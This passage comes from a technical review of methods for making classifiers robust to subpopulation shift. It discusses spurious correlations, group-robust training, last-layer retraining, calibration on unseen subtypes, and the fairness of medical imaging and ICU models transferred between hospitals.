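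They also recommend using $K$ to choose a method for a new dataset, by finding the valid benchmark with the closest $K$ and taking the method that did best there. In their test, this gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets, but the gains were small. Averaged over all eight, the recommended method beat the conventional choice, the method with the best average over all benchmarks, by about 0.4 points. It did about half a point worse than resampling the groups to equal size, the method with the best average over valid benchmarks. This is a reason to test a few simple methods on the new data instead of trusting any ranking. CRT, reweighting, resampling and Group DRO combined high scores with low variation between benchmarks.

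### Choosing the wrong groups

In all these comparisons, the benchmark's designers chose the groups, usually based on the attribute that caused the problem. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when that choice is wrong. They modelled their experiments on a real case where a chest X-ray classifier worked better for one sex than the other. Balancing the data by sex did not help. Researchers later found that the classifier relied on chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men and women.

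Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models on digits, chest X-rays, faces and online comments. They used four training-time methods, including Group DRO and resampling, and gave each method many definitions of the groups. In each training set, a spurious attribute $A$ agreed with the label $Y$ in 95% of the examples with one value of a second attribute $S$, and in 80% of those with the other. On X-rays, $A$ was the presence of a pacemaker and $S$ was the patient's sex. In the test data, all combinations were equally common.

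Grouping by $S$ lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments, even though the standard model did worse for one value of $S$ than for the other. The next table gives accuracy on the worse of the two $S$ groups, averaged over Group DRO and resampling.

| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy, worse $S$ group | Gap between $S$ groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
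| $S$ | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| $A$ and $Y$ | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| $A$, $Y$ and $S$ | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The loss from grouping by $S$ is within the variation between runs, which was over two points. Grouping by $S$ also missed a gain of more than eight points, which is the clearer result. Reducing the gap between the sexes required balancing pacemakers against disease.

Balancing by $S$ changed nothing because each value of $S$ already made up half of the training data, and $A$ still agreed with $Y$ in 87.5% of the examples. Grouping by $A$ and $Y$ removes that association but leaves a smaller imbalance, because 80% of the examples that break the correlation have the same value of $S$. Adding $S$ to the groups removes this imbalance too. Alloula and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how close each grouping could bring the training mixture to the test mixture.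 The divergence was 0.527 with no correction or with groups based on $S$, 0.113 with $A$ and $Y$, and zero with all three. Across the datasets, the absolute correlation between this divergence and test performance ranged from 0.73 to 0.97.

The study did not include last-layer retraining, but the same arithmetic applies to it. In the two-feature model, if the spurious feature agrees with the label in 87.5% of the retraining data and balancing does not change that share, the rule is $2c + 1.95s$ both before and after balancing.

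Alloula and colleagues also found that splitting useful groups more finely did no significant harm, so it is safer to record too many attributes than too few. Random groups, however, generally made results slightly worse. When more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, Group DRO and resampling lost accuracy but still did better than standard training. Because the datasets were partly synthetic, the researchers knew which attribute was to blame, which a practitioner often has to find out first.

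### Many groups, and tables instead of images

The usual benchmarks have only a few groups. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) created thousands by repainting photographs in the colours and textures of 20 visual styles, such as clouds or Chinese painting. For each test they picked $K$ classes and $K$ styles, giving $K^2$ groups. Each class kept all its images in one style, but only a fraction $\mu$ of those in every other style. They compared standard training with Just Train Twice, Group DRO, and subsampling and reweighting by class or by group. They did not test last-layer retraining.

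Simple balancing remained competitive with the more elaborate methods, though the ranking changed with both the number of groups $K$ and $\mu$. Subsampling to equal groups did especially well when the minority groups were small. Standard training caught up as the number of groups grew, and at $K = 12$ no method without group labels was significantly better than standard training on any of the eight datasets tested.

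Mussard and colleagues suggest that a network learns to rely less on style because it sees a variety of styles. A simpler explanation is that, in this design, the spurious cue becomes much less reliable as the number of styles $K$ grows, so a robust method has less to correct. The share of a class's training images in its usual style is $1/(1 + (K-1)\mu)$. With $\mu = 10\%$, this is 91% for two styles but only 48% for twelve.

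Worst-group accuracy is also a poor guide for tuning when there are many groups. With 144 groups, the lowest score may come from a handful of unusual images, and on hard datasets it is often close to zero whatever the settings. Mussard and colleagues tuned group subsampling on the mean accuracy of the three worst groups, and with four or more classes this gave better worst-group accuracy on the test set than tuning on the single worst group. At $K = 8$, even tuning on ordinary accuracy did slightly better than tuning on the single worst group.

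*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (October 2026) extends the evidence to *tabular foundation models*, large pretrained networks that classify the rows of a table. To classify a new row, the model takes labelled rows as context and assigns each of them an attention weight. The probability of a class is the total weight on context rows with that label. The paper compares 30 baselines with a method that freezes the representations and changes only these weights. The method uses Group DRO's objective to train a network with 8,320 parameters, 0.016% of the number in the model TabPFN-3. It needs no group labels because it forms groups by clustering the frozen representations within each class.

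On five datasets about income, bank marketing, credit default, online shopping and taxi trips, the adaptation raised average worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 72.6% and mean accuracy over groups from 73.8% to 79.3%. The training objective mattered far more than the number of parameters. With the ordinary loss, worst-group accuracy was 48.0% when the whole model was fine-tuned and 47.3% when only the small network was trained. With the robust loss, it was 69.0% and 72.6%. In a simulation with two minority groups, only 23% of a typical minority row's attention went to context rows from its own group before the adaptation, compared with 56% after. The frozen representations contained the information needed to recognize the group, as they had in the image networks of 2022. Newer models had the same weakness, and the worst-group accuracy of TabPFN-3.5 rose from 49.3% to 71.5% with the adaptation.

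The gains were smaller on income data from the US census. Average worst-group accuracy across Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan rose from 66.8% to 71.1%, but in Massachusetts it fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. When the model was trained on one state and tested on another, the average rose from 64.2% to 68.3%, but accuracy for the Massachusetts and Michigan pair fell from 71.9% to 66.4%. Both losses occurred where worst-group accuracy was highest before adaptation.

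## Tests on shifts the correction was not fitted to

Benchmarks usually test a correction on new examples from the same groups that supplied its fitting data. The mildest shift changes only how common the groups are. Harder tests change the backgrounds or style of the images, add a second misleading cue, or include kinds of object absent from training.

### New group shares

DROPS rescales a model's class probabilities to protect against a range of group mixtures, so Wei and colleagues also evaluated it on a range. They started with equal group shares and let the shares move by up to $\delta$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, in whichever direction hurt the model most. With four groups, if the other three stay equal to one another, $\delta = 0.05$ lets the worst group grow from 25% of the data to 39%, and $\delta = 0.5$ lets it grow to 73%.

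| | Equal shares | $\delta = 0.05$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | Worst group only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard training | 88.1% | 84.3% | 76.7% | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds, DROPS | 88.6% | 85.5% | 80.4% | 77.1% |
| Waterbirds, DFR | 93.3% | 93.0% | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| Waterbirds, DFR with DROPS | 93.4% | 93.1% | 92.5% | 92.0% |
| CelebA, standard training | 81.2% | 73.8% | 57.8% | 44.9% |
| CelebA, DROPS | 89.1% | 86.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

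A single multiplier raised worst-group accuracy by 35 points on CelebA but by only six on Waterbirds, where the two backgrounds need corrections in opposite directions. On CelebA, it also lowered average accuracy by 4.7 points, measured at the training proportions. DFR's accuracy barely falls as $\delta$ grows, because its four group accuracies are nearly equal, and adding DROPS to it made no visible difference on Waterbirds. Wei and colleagues report a clearer gain from combining the two methods on CelebA.

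The rows of the table differ only in how they weight the same four group accuracies. The test includes no new kinds of image, so we can't use it to judge whether those accuracies would be as high on other kinds.

Wei and colleagues ran a similar test with classes in place of groups. They thinned out CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until the largest class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest. With DROPS fitted for $\delta = 0.9$, accuracy on the worst mixture within $\delta = 1.0$ was 75.5%, compared with 64.5% for post-hoc logit adjustment, which aims at equal class shares, and 43.3% for ordinary training. DROPS still did better when they measured the distance between mixtures with a different divergence from the one in its objective. On the 100-class CIFAR-100, average accuracy was about half a point lower with DROPS than with logit adjustment.

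In their tests of test-time label-shift adaptation (TTLSA), Sun and colleagues went further and reversed the association between cue and label. They trained a network to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on images whose colour matched the label 95% of the time, and tested it on 21 mixtures in which the match ranged from 100% down to 0%. They measured the probability that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other.

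The model with standard training got steadily worse as the match declined. Models trained to ignore the colour performed about equally well on every mixture. TTLSA did at least as well as both on every mixture. Its performance was lowest at a match of 50%, where it only equalled the models that ignore colour, and rose towards either end. The average accuracies of three rules in the two-feature model follow the same U shape.

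| Share of new data in which $s$ agrees with the label | Old rule, $2c + 2.94s$ | Balanced rule, $2c$ | Rule adapted to the new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.0% | 84.1% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 65.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 35.2% | 84.1% | 96.0% |

A cue that is nearly always wrong is as informative as one that is nearly always right, provided the direction of the association is known. TTLSA estimated this from unlabelled batches of 64 or 512 images, and with the larger batches its results were closer to those of a version given the true group shares. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern on chest X-rays when they predicted fluid around the lungs and varied its association with the patient's sex.

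The shifts in the standard benchmarks are smaller. On Waterbirds, where unusual pairings are much more common in the test set than in training, TTLSA raised average accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2%. On CelebA and MultiNLI, where the group shares hardly change, TTLSA came within half a point of standard training. On CivilComments, it reached 85.0%, against 88.0% for standard training, even though the largest group grew from 55% to 65% of the data, a shift TTLSA could in principle adapt to. Sun and colleagues explain that standard training produced features suited to this majority, while TTLSA trains its network as if all groups were equally common. Rescaling the outputs afterwards did not make up the difference.

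In all these experiments, the distribution of examples within each group stayed the same. Sun and colleagues expect TTLSA to help little when that distribution changes, but they did not test this. The two-feature model suggests that TTLSA can then reduce accuracy. At the new site described earlier, the core feature has a mean of 0.5 instead of 1 for examples with $y = +1$ and $s = -1$. If all four groups are equally common there, half of the examples with $s = -1$ have the label +1. Expectation maximization still uses the old mean, so the weaker signals lower its estimate of this share to about 37%. The corrected rule therefore requires stronger evidence to predict +1, when it should require weaker evidence. Accuracy in the affected group is about 59%, compared with 69.1% for the balanced rule without adaptation.

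### New backgrounds and textures

Kirichenko and colleagues fitted last layers on one kind of altered image and tested them on others. Their first tests used nine broad classes from ImageNet and the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The classes differed from the original ones, so even the baseline needed a new last layer, which they fitted on 45,000 ordinary photographs. They fitted the DFR last layer on images that combine objects and backgrounds at random.

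The baseline classified 92% of the objects correctly on a black background and 86% on random backgrounds, so misleading backgrounds lowered its accuracy by about six points. DFR improved accuracy on both, and also on objects pasted onto paintings, a kind of background absent from its fitting data. When Kirichenko and colleagues mixed ordinary photographs into that data, the classifier also kept most of its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The small remaining loss is to be expected, since real backgrounds often help identify the object.

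The painted backgrounds look new, but they break the same association as the random photographs. A last layer that gives less weight to background features protects against both. In ImageNet-R, the objects themselves look different, because the dataset contains drawings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of them. DFR brought only a small improvement there, and only when it used all 45,000 random-background images.

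The second set of tests concerned texture. A network trained on ImageNet usually classifies an image with the shape of one object and the texture of another by its texture. The *shape bias* is the share of such images on which the prediction matches the shape. Earlier researchers had raised it by training on stylized images, in which an artistic style replaces the original texture. Kirichenko and colleagues tested how much of this increase they could get by training only a new last layer on the features of an ordinary network. ImageNet-C in the table is ImageNet with added noise, blur and similar damage.

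| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary images | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Whole network, stylized images | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Whole network, both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Last layer only, stylized images | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Last layer only, both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |

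Retraining the last layer on stylized images alone raised the shape bias by 12.6 points, about a fifth of the gain from training the whole network. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 11 points and made the network perform worse on damaged ones.

The rows for ImageNet-R and damaged images are more informative, because the retrained last layer kept nearly all its ordinary accuracy there. Retraining the last layer gained 3.4 points on ImageNet-R, compared with 3.8 for training the whole network, but only 0.9 points on damaged images, compared with 5.9. This network apparently already had features useful for recognizing renditions but lacked most of the features that withstand noise and blur. The finding about renditions may not hold for other networks, since the same retraining of a vision transformer helped on damaged images but not on ImageNet-R.

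Shape bias is a weak guide to robustness. Earlier researchers had trained a ResNet-50 on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned it on ordinary ones. Its shape bias was 20.5%, slightly below that of the ordinary network, yet it was more accurate on all three test sets. Kirichenko and colleagues infer that the last layer strongly influences shape bias, so a network with good shape features can still give more weight to texture.

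They also cite Lee and colleagues (2022), who found that the best layers to retrain depend on the type of shift. Retraining only those layers and freezing the others is called *surgical fine-tuning*. A plausible explanation is that when only the association between background and label changes, the features remain usable and the last layer needs new weights. Noise changes the pixels, which disturbs the first layers and the inputs to every later layer, so the information may be lost before it reaches the last layer. Repairing an early layer requires examples of the new kind of image, which are not available when a correction is fitted in advance.

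### Several shortcuts at once

So far each dataset has had one known spurious feature, or *shortcut*. Real data may contain several, which leads to what Li and colleagues (2023) call a "Whac-A-Mole" problem, in which suppressing one shortcut strengthens another. Adding a second spurious feature $t$ to the two-feature model shows one way this can happen. Suppose $t$ agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples, independently of $c$ and $s$ within each label. The best rule on the training data is then $2c + 2.94s + 2.20t$. Balancing the groups defined by the label and $s$ removes the $s$ term, leaving $2c + 2.20t$.

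| $s$ | $t$ | Share of training data | No balancing | Balanced for $s$ | Balanced for $s$ and $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 85.5% | >99.9% | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 9.5% | 91.5% | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Disagrees | Agrees | 4.5% | 73.5% | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | 0.5% | 5.8% | 46.1% | 84.1% |

The correction leaves the weight on $t$ unchanged, but accuracy falls by half on the examples where only $t$ misleads, because $s$ outweighed $t$ on those examples in the original rule. Someone who had recorded only $s$ would not notice this loss, because worst-group accuracy across the groups defined by the label and $s$ rises from 66.7% to 93.0%.

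Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove a related result about Group DRO. Suppose there are two groups and Group DRO receives only the second. Group DRO will lower that group's risk unless standard training already achieves the lowest possible risk on it. But standard training minimizes the weighted sum of the two risks, so if the second group's risk falls, the first group's must rise. For any number of groups, the theorem states that there is at least one group for which, when it is omitted, either standard training was already optimal for the remaining groups or some solution of Group DRO is worse than standard training for the omitted group. The theorem does not imply that omitting a group always raises that group's risk.

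### Groups nobody listed

The same paper tests MARLA, the later version of LEIA, which corrects the class scores along the few directions in feature space where a model's errors concentrate. The correction uses no group labels, but its settings still have to be tuned, and Gourabathina and colleagues tuned them with three levels of knowledge of the groups. With no knowledge, they tuned on worst-class accuracy. With partial knowledge, they tuned on worst-group accuracy for one recorded attribute, such as race, and then scored the model on all groups, such as every combination of race and gender. With full knowledge, they tuned on all the groups used in the final score.

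Two of their seven datasets are tables of clinical data. GRACE is an international registry of patients with acute heart disease, and MIMIC-IV comes from intensive-care records. All figures below are worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | Standard training | MARLA, no groups known | MARLA, one attribute known | MARLA, all groups known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 90.1% | | 90.7% |
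| CelebA | 57.6% | 82.8% | | 85.0% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 69.7% | | 69.6% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 71.6% | 65.2% to 66.8% | 72.9% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 75.3% | 73.4% (race), 73.3% (gender) | 75.2% |
| GRACE | 93.3% | 94.2% | 92.6% (age), 95.0% (sex) | 95.0% |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1% | 78.2% | 78.5% (race), 79.1% (gender) | 79.0% |

Without group knowledge, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of the seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. Full group knowledge added at most 2.2 points. Other methods make better use of group knowledge when it is available, and the best of them reached 89.4% on CelebA and 73.4% on MultiNLI.

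Partial group knowledge was sometimes no better than none. On CheXpert, MARLA did about two points worse when Gourabathina and colleagues tuned it on race or gender alone than when they tuned it on the classes, though this is close to the variation between runs. The drop was larger for DFR. Its class-balanced version, which uses no group labels, scored 75.8%, while the version with race labels scored 63.9% and varied by more than ten points between runs. MARLA's drop was larger on CivilComments than on CheXpert, but it is hard to interpret. Standard training scored 63.2% on CivilComments in the comparison without group knowledge and 48.0% in the one with partial knowledge, so the two comparisons probably differ in more than the tuning.

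Several methods that normally rely on a validation set with group labels performed much worse without one. On GRACE, AFR fell to 52.7% and SELF to 46.7%, both far below standard training. The published scores of methods classed as free of group labels may therefore depend on group labels in the validation set.

MARLA seems to be stable because it restricts the correction to a few directions. When Gourabathina and colleagues let the correction change the whole last layer, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert. But the correction can also have too few directions. On artificial data with several minority groups that each needed its own direction, worst-group accuracy recovered only once the correction had as many directions as there were groups.

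All the groups in these tests also occur in the data on which MARLA fits its correction. The data must include these groups, though nobody has to identify them. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot find a failure that is absent from its fitting data or recover a feature that the network has not learned.

### Subtypes missing from training

An animal classifier will eventually be given a breed or species that was missing from its training data. Retraining the last layer with DFR did not help with such cases in SubpopBench, where it scored slightly below standard training on Living17. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) examined the predicted probabilities as well as the predictions in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, which matters for any correction that rescales probabilities.

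They trained networks from scratch to predict broad categories and tested them on subtypes left out of training. On iNaturalist, for example, the categories are 25 orders of living things, such as beetles, and the networks trained on half of the species in each order. The table gives results for a ResNet-50. Confidence is the average probability the network gives its own answer. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the predictions into 15 bins by confidence.

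| Dataset | Accuracy, seen → unseen subtypes | Confidence, seen → unseen | Calibration error, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3 → 19.3 |

Accuracy fell by 13 to 39 points, but confidence by only 4 to 16. The four other network designs in the study behaved similarly.

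Networks lose more confidence when an image is visibly damaged than when it shows an unseen subtype. Su and colleagues added noise, blur and other damage to images of the seen subtypes until accuracy had dropped by as much as it did on the unseen ones. Confidence fell by 17.3 points on average for the damaged images and by 9.9 for the unseen subtypes.

The usual correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides all class scores by one constant. When fitted on seen subtypes, it reduced the calibration error on the 25 ImageNet categories from 2.5 to 1.4 for seen subtypes, but only from 21.7 to 17.8 for unseen ones. On iNaturalist, it reduced the error on unseen species more, from 19.3 to 8.3. *Vector scaling*, which has separate settings for each class, transferred worse on Living-17 and Nonliving-26, probably because it overfitted the seen subtypes. A constant fitted on the unseen subtypes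 closed most of the gap, so one constant was adequate and the problem was the data used to fit it. Choosing that constant in practice would require knowing which inputs are unfamiliar.

Su and colleagues therefore tried to detect images from unseen subtypes. They set the threshold to flag 5% of images from seen subtypes. Flagging images with low-confidence predictions then caught only 12% to 16% of those from unseen subtypes, and 6% on iNaturalist. Flagging images by their distance from familiar examples in feature space did slightly worse than chance. A network that learns only the broad label isn't trained to separate the subtypes, so the features of a new subtype can fall among those of the old ones.

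Two changes to training did help. On ImageNet, starting from pretrained weights reduced the increase in calibration error from 19.2 to 12.8 points and made unseen subtypes much easier to detect in feature space. Training on more subtypes per category also helped. Overconfidence was greatest in categories with few training subtypes and smallest in those with many, such as dogs, which had 117. In a controlled test with the same number of images per category, going from one training subtype to four reduced the increase in calibration error from 31 to 23 points. If the number of new labels is fixed, it is probably better to spread them over many subtypes.

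These results matter for the prior correction, DROPS and TTLSA because all three need calibrated probabilities. If a network is too confident in a wrong answer, a correction factor that should change the answer may not change it.

### Predicting failure from familiar data

It would help to know in advance which models will fail. Earlier research had found that, for many shifts, plotting models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data gives points close to a straight line. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, tested whether this holds for subpopulation shifts. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets in which a majority group made up, for instance, 90% of the training data, and tested them on equal shares of majority and minority groups.

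In three of the datasets, the minority was merely rare, and the points formed a nearly straight line when the accuracies were plotted on a probit scale, which stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. In the other three, including Waterbirds, the label was correlated with a spurious feature, and the points followed a curve even on the probit scale. Along part of that curve, models with higher accuracy on the majority consistently had lower accuracy on the minority.

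The three rules compared in the theory section show why this can happen. On the training mixture, $2c + 2.94s$ has the highest average accuracy, followed by $2c + s$ and then $2c$. On an equal mixture of the groups, they score 65.6%, 81.2% and 84.1%, so the order is reversed and selecting by accuracy on the training mixture would pick the worst rule. Real models also differ in the quality of their core features, and better core features raise both accuracies, which bends the trend upwards again.

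Liang and colleagues confirmed the role of the spurious feature by strengthening its association with the label, which made the curve more pronounced. They kept the total number of images fixed, as well as the number in each class and the number with each attribute value. Models trained with Group DRO followed a similar curve. The study did not include last-layer retraining, which may restore some predictability. In a comparison by Izmailov and colleagues, worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining rose roughly in line with the original average accuracy on three of four datasets, perhaps because the networks then differed mainly in their features.

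Other methods try to predict accuracy from unlabelled data in the new setting. One uses how often pairs of models give the same answer. Liang and colleagues found that it predicted accuracy almost perfectly when there was no spurious feature, but overestimated accuracy when there was one. It overestimates because two models that rely on the same spurious feature, such as the background, give the same wrong answers.

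*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such predictors on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance, which is 1 if the predictor puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses them. The average correlation across the ten predictors was 0.75 for artificial damage to small photographs and 0.71 for NICO++, where the backgrounds change. For the worst groups of Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, the average was 0.06, 0.04 and −0.25. No predictor exceeded 0.7 on more than one of these three, and the one that exceeded it on Waterbirds, with 0.83, scored −0.75 on CheXpert.

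Some of this failure comes from the design of the test. One predictor had a correlation of −0.96 on Waterbirds, which is too consistent to be noise. This predictor compares the labels a model predicts for the new data with the true labels in the validation set, where 22% of the birds are waterbirds. But the new data consisted only of waterbirds on land. A perfect model would label 100% of them as waterbirds, far from 22%, so the predictor would predict poor performance.

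The rest of the evidence does point to the spurious feature. Yu and colleagues applied the five predictors that do not depend on a mixture of labels to single categories of PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The predictors' average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 for each category, compared with 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert. Yu and colleagues suspect overconfidence, since a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women can predict with high confidence that a blond man is not blond. PACS differs from the other three datasets in other ways too, so this is not a controlled comparison.

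The dependable alternative is to label examples from the new setting. With 100 labelled examples from a group, the standard error of its accuracy is at most five percentage points, which is small enough to notice the larger failures described here. Finding those examples takes the most work. If waterbirds on land are as rare in the new data as they were in training, a random sample needs about 8,600 images to include 100 of them.

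## Observations across hospitals

Researchers built most of the shifts described so far, which let them change one thing at a time. When a model moves to another hospital, the group shares, the patients, the equipment and the labelling usually change together. Collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) appear in 3.4% of the X-rays in the Boston dataset MIMIC-CXR, 0.3% in a Spanish dataset and 28.4% in a dataset from Maryland. People over 80 make up 23% of the Spanish dataset and less than 1% of the Maryland one.

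*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines how moving a model to a new hospital affects subgroups. The team, most of whom had also built SubpopBench, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five outside datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models cover every combination of four labels, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The labels are pneumothorax, fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart, and "no finding", which marks an X-ray without any disease. The training methods are standard training, resampling, Group DRO, averaging the model's weights during training, and two adversarial methods, which penalize the network if a second network can predict the attribute from its features.

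The study measured fairness by comparing how often a model misses disease in two groups, such as patients aged 18–40 and patients aged 80–100. This *fairness gap* differs from worst-group accuracy because it can also shrink when the better-served group does worse.

### Fairness at home and elsewhere

On new patients from MIMIC-CXR itself, standard training left gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Group DRO and adversarial training could nearly close such gaps with little loss of overall performance. But among the "no finding" models, those with smaller gaps in missed disease had larger differences in calibration error between groups. The correlation between the two was −0.85 for age.

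Models that ranked patients more accurately on the home dataset also did so on the outside datasets, for every combination of label and attribute. Fairness carried over much less reliably. Of the 16 combinations, five showed a negative correlation between the fairness gap on the home dataset and the gap outside, and three showed a positive correlation below 0.5. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so the fairest models at home were also the fairest outside. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so choosing the fairest model at home would tend to give one of the less fair models outside.

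Yang and colleagues chose decision thresholds separately for each dataset, so a badly placed overall threshold probably does not explain these failures. But the evidence on race is narrow. Of the five outside datasets, only CheXpert records race, so half of the 16 combinations depend on patients from a single American hospital system.

All six methods act during training, so the study offers only indirect evidence about last-layer retraining, which it did not test. Its explanation of subgroup gaps at outside hospitals applies more broadly, to any model used at a new hospital without being updated.

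### Splitting the outside gap

Write $E_g^{\text{home}}$ and $E_g^{\text{new}}$ for a model's error rate on group $g$ at the two sites. The gap between groups 1 and 2 at the new site is then

$$E_1^{\text{new}} - E_2^{\text{new}} = \big(E_1^{\text{home}} - E_2^{\text{home}}\big) + \big(E_1^{\text{new}} - E_1^{\text{home}}\big) - \big(E_2^{\text{new}} - E_2^{\text{home}}\big)$$

The first bracket is the home gap, and the other two are how each group changes in the move. The equation is true by definition, but it separates what a developer can control at home from what happens later.

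In one example, Yang and colleagues trained a "no finding" model on CheXpert in the standard way and then tested it on MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, it wrongly declared sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate, with a gap of −0.1 points (women minus men). On MIMIC-CXR, the error rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. (The rounded figures give 3.0.) Nearly all of the new gap came from this unequal increase, and no amount of balancing the two groups on CheXpert would have removed it. The same thing happens in the theory section's example, where halving the core signal for one group turns a gap of zero into a gap of 15 points.

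The decomposition shows where the change occurred, but not why. Women's X-rays may have differed more between the two hospitals than men's, or the hospitals may have labelled them differently. In the other cases the team decomposed, the unequal effect of the move was also a significant part of the gap at the outside hospital.

In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) found similar variation in intensive care with a much simpler model. Using data on 70,126 stays at 179 American hospitals, they fitted logistic regressions to predict death in hospital from 14 measurements. They tested transfer among the ten largest hospitals, with 1,631 stays from each. The models missed deaths at different rates for African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken as one group, than for all other patients. The median difference was 9.3 percentage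 points (interquartile range 4.6 to 16.8), and the group that fared worse varied. Neither overall accuracy nor calibration indicated which hospitals would have large differences.

Chance accounts for some of this variation. If 6% of 1,631 patients die and a fifth of those who die belong to the minority group, the model's miss rate for that group is estimated from about 20 deaths. If the model misses 30% of deaths, the standard error of that estimate is about ten percentage points. One hospital had only 74 minority stays, so at typical death rates it would have had between three and seven deaths in that group.

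When Singh and colleagues pooled hospitals into four regions and used 5,000 stays from each, the median difference fell from 9.3 to 4.0 points. They conclude that pooling does not solve the problem, and differences did remain. However, the fall is hard to interpret because larger samples also reduce chance variation. For models moved from the Northeast to the West, the difference was 8.1 points (95% interval −3.8 to 19.7).

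Their search for causes gives better evidence that the groups themselves changed. They used an algorithm that infers possible causal links from patterns of dependence, and found that race was directly linked to nine of the clinical variables, four of which also varied between hospitals. A relationship between measurements and mortality learned at one hospital may therefore be wrong for a group at another, even if the group is equally common at both.

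### Choosing a model by what its features reveal

Yang and colleagues looked for a way to choose a model using only home data, since a developer may have no data from the next hospital. They used a linear probe to predict the patient's attribute from each network's frozen features. The better the probe did, the larger the model's home gap tended to be. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex.

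They then compared eight ways of choosing a model, considering only models whose overall performance was close to that of the best standard model. For each of 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute, they measured how much larger the chosen model's gap was than the smallest gap any of the models achieved. Choosing the model whose features predicted the attribute least accurately gave a smaller average excess than choosing the model with the smallest home gap. Among the training methods, one of the two adversarial methods had the smallest average excess.

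The reported p-values probably overstate how certain the advantage is. One of them is about $10^{-94}$, which a rank test on two sets of 42 values could not produce. It seems to come from comparing 1,000 random resamplings of the results for each criterion, and with enough resamplings even a slight difference gives a tiny p-value.

Last-layer retraining cannot reduce the attribute information in the features, but the criterion could still help someone choose which network to freeze. A more recent experiment with frozen features is discouraging on this point. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) froze Rad-DINO, a general-purpose X-ray network, and trained three kinds of classifier on top of it to recognize eight findings in MIMIC-CXR. The classifiers were a linear layer, a small neural network, and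 a larger module that combines features from four of Rad-DINO's layers.

Performance was measured by the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the finding above a random patient without it. The larger module performed best for all eight findings and raised the AUROC for pneumonia from 0.791 to 0.855. It also revealed the most about race, but performance differences between groups did not grow consistently. When the module used only early layers, it revealed the least about race but produced the largest performance differences.

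The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. If a model adds the same amount to every older patient's score, the ranking within that age group stays the same, and so does the group's AUROC. But more older patients now exceed a shared threshold, so the model misses fewer sick people among them than among younger patients. Gupta and colleagues could have overlooked this kind of shortcut, whereas Yang and colleagues would have found it. The 2026 experiment also used only one network and one hospital's data, with no external test. Still, it gives a reason to measure group differences directly instead of inferring them from what the features encode.

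### Finding out what changed

With some data from the new site, one can test which parts of the distribution have shifted. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) starts from a causal diagram. For skin disease, age and sex influence which condition a patient has, and age, sex and condition all influence what the photographs look like. The site may also affect each of these variables.

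The test for whether the site affects a variable directly reweights the patients so that the variable's known causes have the same distribution at both sites, then compares the variable's average at each site. If eczema is still more common at one site after reweighting to match age and sex, differences in age and sex do not explain the gap.

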